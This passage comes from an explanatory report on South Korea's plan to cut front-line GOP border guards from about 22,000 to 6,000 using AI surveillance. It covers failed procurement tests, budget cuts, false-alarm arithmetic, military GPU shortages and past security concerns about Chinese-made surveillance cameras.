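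DAPA is reportedly considering whether the requirements or the test conditions are too strict. They may be, since five attempts by bidders have failed. But Yang says the military relaxed its requirements for the first-generation system too, with poor results. The National Assembly's defence committee wants DAPA to rewrite the requirements to match field conditions, which could make them harder to meet.

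On 16 November 2026 the committee also cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5.1 billion, which makes it difficult to start the main work in 2027. Lawmakers had already cut 30 billion won from the project in July 2025 because testing was delayed. Observers now expect the system to arrive at least a year late. The full Assembly was due to vote on the budget on 2 December, and it is not clear whether the cut survived.

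The army is still moving towards AI surveillance. In October 2026 it told lawmakers that it would convert guarding of the GOP line and the coast from a troop-based to an AI-based system (박, 2026, *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화*). That month, DAPA awarded IntelliVIX a 6.2 billion won contract to develop an "AI guard" meant to detect a person 500 metres away in fog, rain or snow (이데일리, 2026, *“500m 밖도 잡는다”…인텔리빅스, 방사청 62억원 수주 ‘AI 경계병’ 개발*). In the academy's experiment, the thermal camera began to lose a man in real fog at 110 metres, even with radar guiding it.

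## Can AI surveillance replace most of the soldiers on the line?

AI could take over much of the routine watching on the GOP line, but soldiers would still have to judge its alarms and go out to the fence. The Ministry of National Defense wants about a quarter of the present guards to do this work. No published test shows that a force this small, even with better equipment, would catch as many intruders as the present one.

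### The April 2026 plan

On 7 April 2026 Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back told reporters that an AI-based system would let the military cut the guards on the GOP line from about 22,000 to about 6,000. The other guards would move back from the fence, and mobile response units would deal with intruders. The Coast Guard would take over surveillance of the shore, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. Ahn soon added on Facebook that the cut would come in phases, with a target date of 2040. He called it "a necessity, not a choice", according to TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*.

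The Ministry of National Defense was moving toward unmanned border security before Ahn took over. Its earlier policy page, *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, listed an "unmanned GOP security system" to demonstrate and expand, and Ahn's plan then specified a number of troops and a date.

His reason was demographic. South Korea's active force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Ahn expects the number of conscripts to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000. He based the lower figure on about 118,000 births in 2023, which is too few to produce that many conscripts. The birth figure probably counts only boys, who will reach military age in the early 2040s, while the 160,000 may be for an earlier year. Stars and Stripes also cites a forecast of 100,000 eligible men a year by 2045, which fits the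 births better.

Ahn also said it was "physically impossible" to keep hundreds of thousands of troops standing along the fence. The GOP guards number 22,000, or about 5 percent of the active force. If they shrank in proportion to Ahn's conscript figures, about 16,000 would remain, and about 10,000 would remain even under the forecast for 2045. The shortage of young men explains why the ministry wants fewer guards, but a cut to 6,000 also assumes that equipment can make up the difference.

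The ministry could reasonably answer that it needs its scarce soldiers more urgently elsewhere. Asia Economy's *Ahn Gyu-baek* reports that Ahn's wider plan for 2040 keeps 350,000 combat troops and gives much of the other work to civilians, contractors and reservists.

### New guard units under a new minister

*Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports on the reorganization the Army set out in October 2026. The Army plans to form the first dedicated GOP security groups under the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions on 1 October 2027. If these groups work well, larger brigades under the corps will follow. The brigades of a front-line division now take turns guarding the GOP line. A dedicated unit would free the others to train, a big change for the 22nd, whose three brigades were all on guard duty in 2021.

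Permanent units might also get better at using the equipment, but that depends on who serves in them, because conscripts leave after about a year and a half. Ahn wanted around 50,000 technical specialists, some of them conscripts who would sign on for four or five years. "Technology alone is not enough," he told a seminar in June (Jeon, 2026, *Defense minister calls for AI-driven military overhaul to meet shifting war paradigm*).

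Some of the manpower savings could come from work other than watching the fence. The ministry plans to try hiring civilians for non-combat tasks at GOP units from 2027, according to 이데일리's *軍, 내년부터 GOP 비전투 업무 민간위탁…전방부대 운영체계 바꾼다* (2026). The Army also wants to link its information systems and run them with AI in every unit by 2034. On the front, it will start with one GOP site and one guard post in 2027, according to 이's *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대* (2026).

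Ahn was no longer minister by then. His successor, Kang Shin-chul, had visited a GOP battalion as minister by 24 September (김, 2026, *강신철 국방장관, 최전방 7사단 방문…“적 도발 땐 가차 없이 대응*). The shift to AI continues under Kang, but it is unclear whether the target of 6,000 still stands. In his opening statement at his confirmation hearing, Kang backed defence reform and AI but gave no troop figure for the GOP, iNews24 reported. He is not publicly known to have repeated or dropped the target since.

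### Who is the weaker watcher?

In the Goseong crossings, soldiers missed eight of a man's ten appearances on camera in February 2021, and the soldier at the screens missed all five in January 2022. Asia Economy's 2024 commentary on the guard system concluded that no surveillance method is as reliable as humans, a broader claim than these crossings support. The commentary also misdates the 2022 crossing to January 2021 and places it in a drainage channel instead of on the fence.

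Soldiers did better in November 2020, when they saw a man on a thermal observation device (TOD) but the fence sensor did not go off. This suggests a narrower and more convincing argument for keeping them, which is that people and sensors tend to fail for different reasons, so one can catch what the other misses. The military would lose some of that protection if it relied on a single automated system.

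The Korea Herald editorial on Daum News, by contrast, blamed the 2022 crossing on people rather than equipment and called for stricter discipline among the sentries. But that diagnosis could equally support Ahn's plan, since software does not get bored or distracted by phone calls.

The most serious mistakes that evening came after the fence alarm had sounded. A clear picture labelled "person" might have made the alarm harder to dismiss, but soldiers would still have had to search the snow for footprints and call the commander. Ahn's plan would leave fewer soldiers near the fence to do either.

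A force of 22,000 guards on a 250-kilometre line averages 88 per kilometre, and a force of 6,000 would average 24. Both figures include people who are asleep, cooking or in a control room. If a third of the smaller force were on duty at any time, there would be eight per kilometre.

That may still be enough for a lone intruder, if someone recognizes him. The man in 2022 took more than four hours to get from the fence to the MDL. Stationing the response troops farther back would delay them by minutes, or perhaps half an hour on mountain roads, while misjudging the alarm delayed the unit by nearly three hours.

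### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms are the best argument for automation and also the reason to be careful with it. An illustrative GOP company with the false alarm rate the JCS measured in 2020, one every 4.5 minutes, would have 320 false alarms a day, or 116,800 a year. If there were one real crossing each year, about one alarm in 117,000 would be genuine. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.999 percent of the time but would miss the real crossing.

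Any company should expect far fewer than one crossing a year, so most operators will finish their service without seeing an alarm caused by a real crossing.

If AI removed 90 percent of the false alarms, the 32 alarms left each day would come 45 minutes apart, and about one in 11,700 would be genuine. The operator would have much more time for each alarm, but it would still almost certainly be false. For even one alarm in a hundred to be genuine, the software would have to remove more than 99.9 percent of the false ones.

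The troop cut would offset part of the gain from fewer false alarms. If control-room crews shrank as much as the guard force as a whole, false alarms would have to fall by 73 percent to keep the number per soldier the same. A 90 percent reduction would cut the number per soldier by about 63 percent. The military could avoid this by taking most of the cut from patrols and sentry posts, but that would leave fewer soldiers to go out and check alarms.

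Fewer false alarms help only if the software doesn't also filter out too many real intruders. For example, operators might respond properly to 50 percent of genuine alarms now and to 80 percent with a lighter load. If the software passes on 90 percent of real intruders, the unit would then respond to 72 percent of them, up from 50 percent. If it passes on only 60 percent, the unit would respond to 48 percent, slightly fewer than with the old system. The break-even point is 62.5 percent.

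These response rates are invented, because the military has not published real ones. The trial system would pass comfortably in clear weather, but its thermal camera would fail in natural fog at 120 metres.

An intruder whom the software filters out is also harder to find later. A colleague can reopen an alarm that an operator wrongly dismissed, but if the software labels a crawling man as an animal, no alarm sounds and nobody knows there is anything to review. The military could reduce this risk by saving the suppressed detections and having someone check a sample every day. It could also send soldiers to the fence unannounced to measure how many intruders get through and to give operators an occasional real alarm.

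### A lone climber and an invading army

A force that can catch one defector may still be too small to respond to an attack. In *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, Koo (2026) cites Israel, which relied on a sensor-equipped fence in 2023 and moved many of its guards to the West Bank before Hamas attacked. Koo accepts that expanding AI surveillance is the right direction and that low birth rates may leave South Korea no choice. But he agrees with Joo Eun-sik, head of the Institute for National Security Strategy, who said, "AI can assist in surveillance, but it cannot fully replace humans."

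Koo's comparison is fair, but it has little to do with image recognition. Soldiers can tell without software that hundreds of armed people are breaking through a fence. To respond, they need enough troops close by, and cameras and data links that still work under fire. The current 22,000 guards could hardly stop a North Korean invasion alone either, since they are spread along the whole line. Their job in an attack would be to raise the alarm and gain time for the combat units behind them. The Army expects its new security groups to give those units more time to train.

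Koo mainly objects to the order of events. He wants the military to improve its thermal devices and cameras, and to secure the routes troops would use to return to the line in an emergency, before it withdraws soldiers. A phased plan running to 2040 leaves time for both. The plan would be easier to trust if the ministry named the test each phase must pass before the next group of soldiers leaves.

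North Korean troops are fortifying their side and working close to the MDL, and the South Korean military plans to strengthen its surveillance in response, according to 박 (2026) in *북한군 MDL 근접하자…軍, DMZ '감시 사각지대' 없앤다*. Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* reports that the military is also restoring guard posts it demolished after the 2018 agreement and adding drones and remote-controlled weapon stations.

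The Army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, is cautious about how fast machines can replace soldiers. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that after a North Korean mine injured three soldiers in the DMZ on 21 September 2026, he said robots and drones should go in instead. He also acknowledged gaps in the technology and warned that a stray drone could cross the MDL and cause an incident. He and the American commander in Korea agreed that such systems need thorough testing first.

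### Does the military have enough computers?

Three weeks after Ahn's announcement, Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* questioned whether the military had the computing power for it. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that train and run most AI models. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 and has around 500. The holdings listed in the article add up to 571, but 480 of those belong to the Agency for Defense Development, a research body, which leaves 91 in the data centres and computer rooms that serve the forces.

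Money for chips would not solve the problem quickly. Last year the agency dropped a plan to buy 320 more because it had nowhere suitable to put them. Security rules forbid the military to use private cloud companies, and it wants its new data centres underground, protected against chemical, biological and electromagnetic attack. It expects them to cost more than 2 trillion won, over four times the price of upgrading the whole GOP line.

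The shortage is real, but it probably does not limit the border system. The 50,000 figure covers all of the military's AI ambitions, and a fence camera needs very little of that computing power. The academy's trial used YOLO v4, an image model designed to run in real time on a single graphics card. The 22nd Division has had its AI cameras since December 2024 without any of the new data centres.

Retraining could be a tighter constraint, because border units would compete with the rest of the military for chips. The Army's AI office assistant runs on just 16 GPUs, and the ministry supplied half of them only in September, according to *Korean Army's AI ambitions hit a GPU bottleneck* (Hwang, 2026). Still, a small image model needs far less computing than a chatbot that serves a whole army. The two failed rounds of field tests are a much better explanation for the delay on the GOP line than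 a chip shortage.

### Malicious code and Chinese cameras

With fewer soldiers at the fence, the military also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the equipment. In November 2020 Ha Tae-kyung, an opposition lawmaker, said a Chinese company had planted malicious code in coastal surveillance cameras before delivering them. Citing an inspection by the Military Security Support Command, he said all 215 devices were affected, Yang reports. Ha said the code was linked through a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, to sites that spread other malicious programs. He also said the inspection had found remote-access services left open, and that someone could redirect the recorded video to another computer.

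The Army denied the main claim, saying an October audit had found no weakness in Chinese-made parts such as the mounts that turn the cameras. On the web page for managing the cameras, the auditors had found one internet address with a history of distributing malicious code, and the Army had deleted it. Ha may have overstated the finding, since an address is not itself a malicious program. But the reply that Yang quotes does not deal with the open services or the redirected video, which could let an outsider in without any planted code. The inspection report is not public, and neither side's account shows that anyone stole footage.

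The military later acted on a similar worry. It removed about 1,300 Chinese-made cameras from its bases after finding that they could connect to a server in China, the news agency Yonhap reported in September 2024. An official said that no footage had leaked and that the cameras had been used to monitor training grounds and base fences, not the DMZ.
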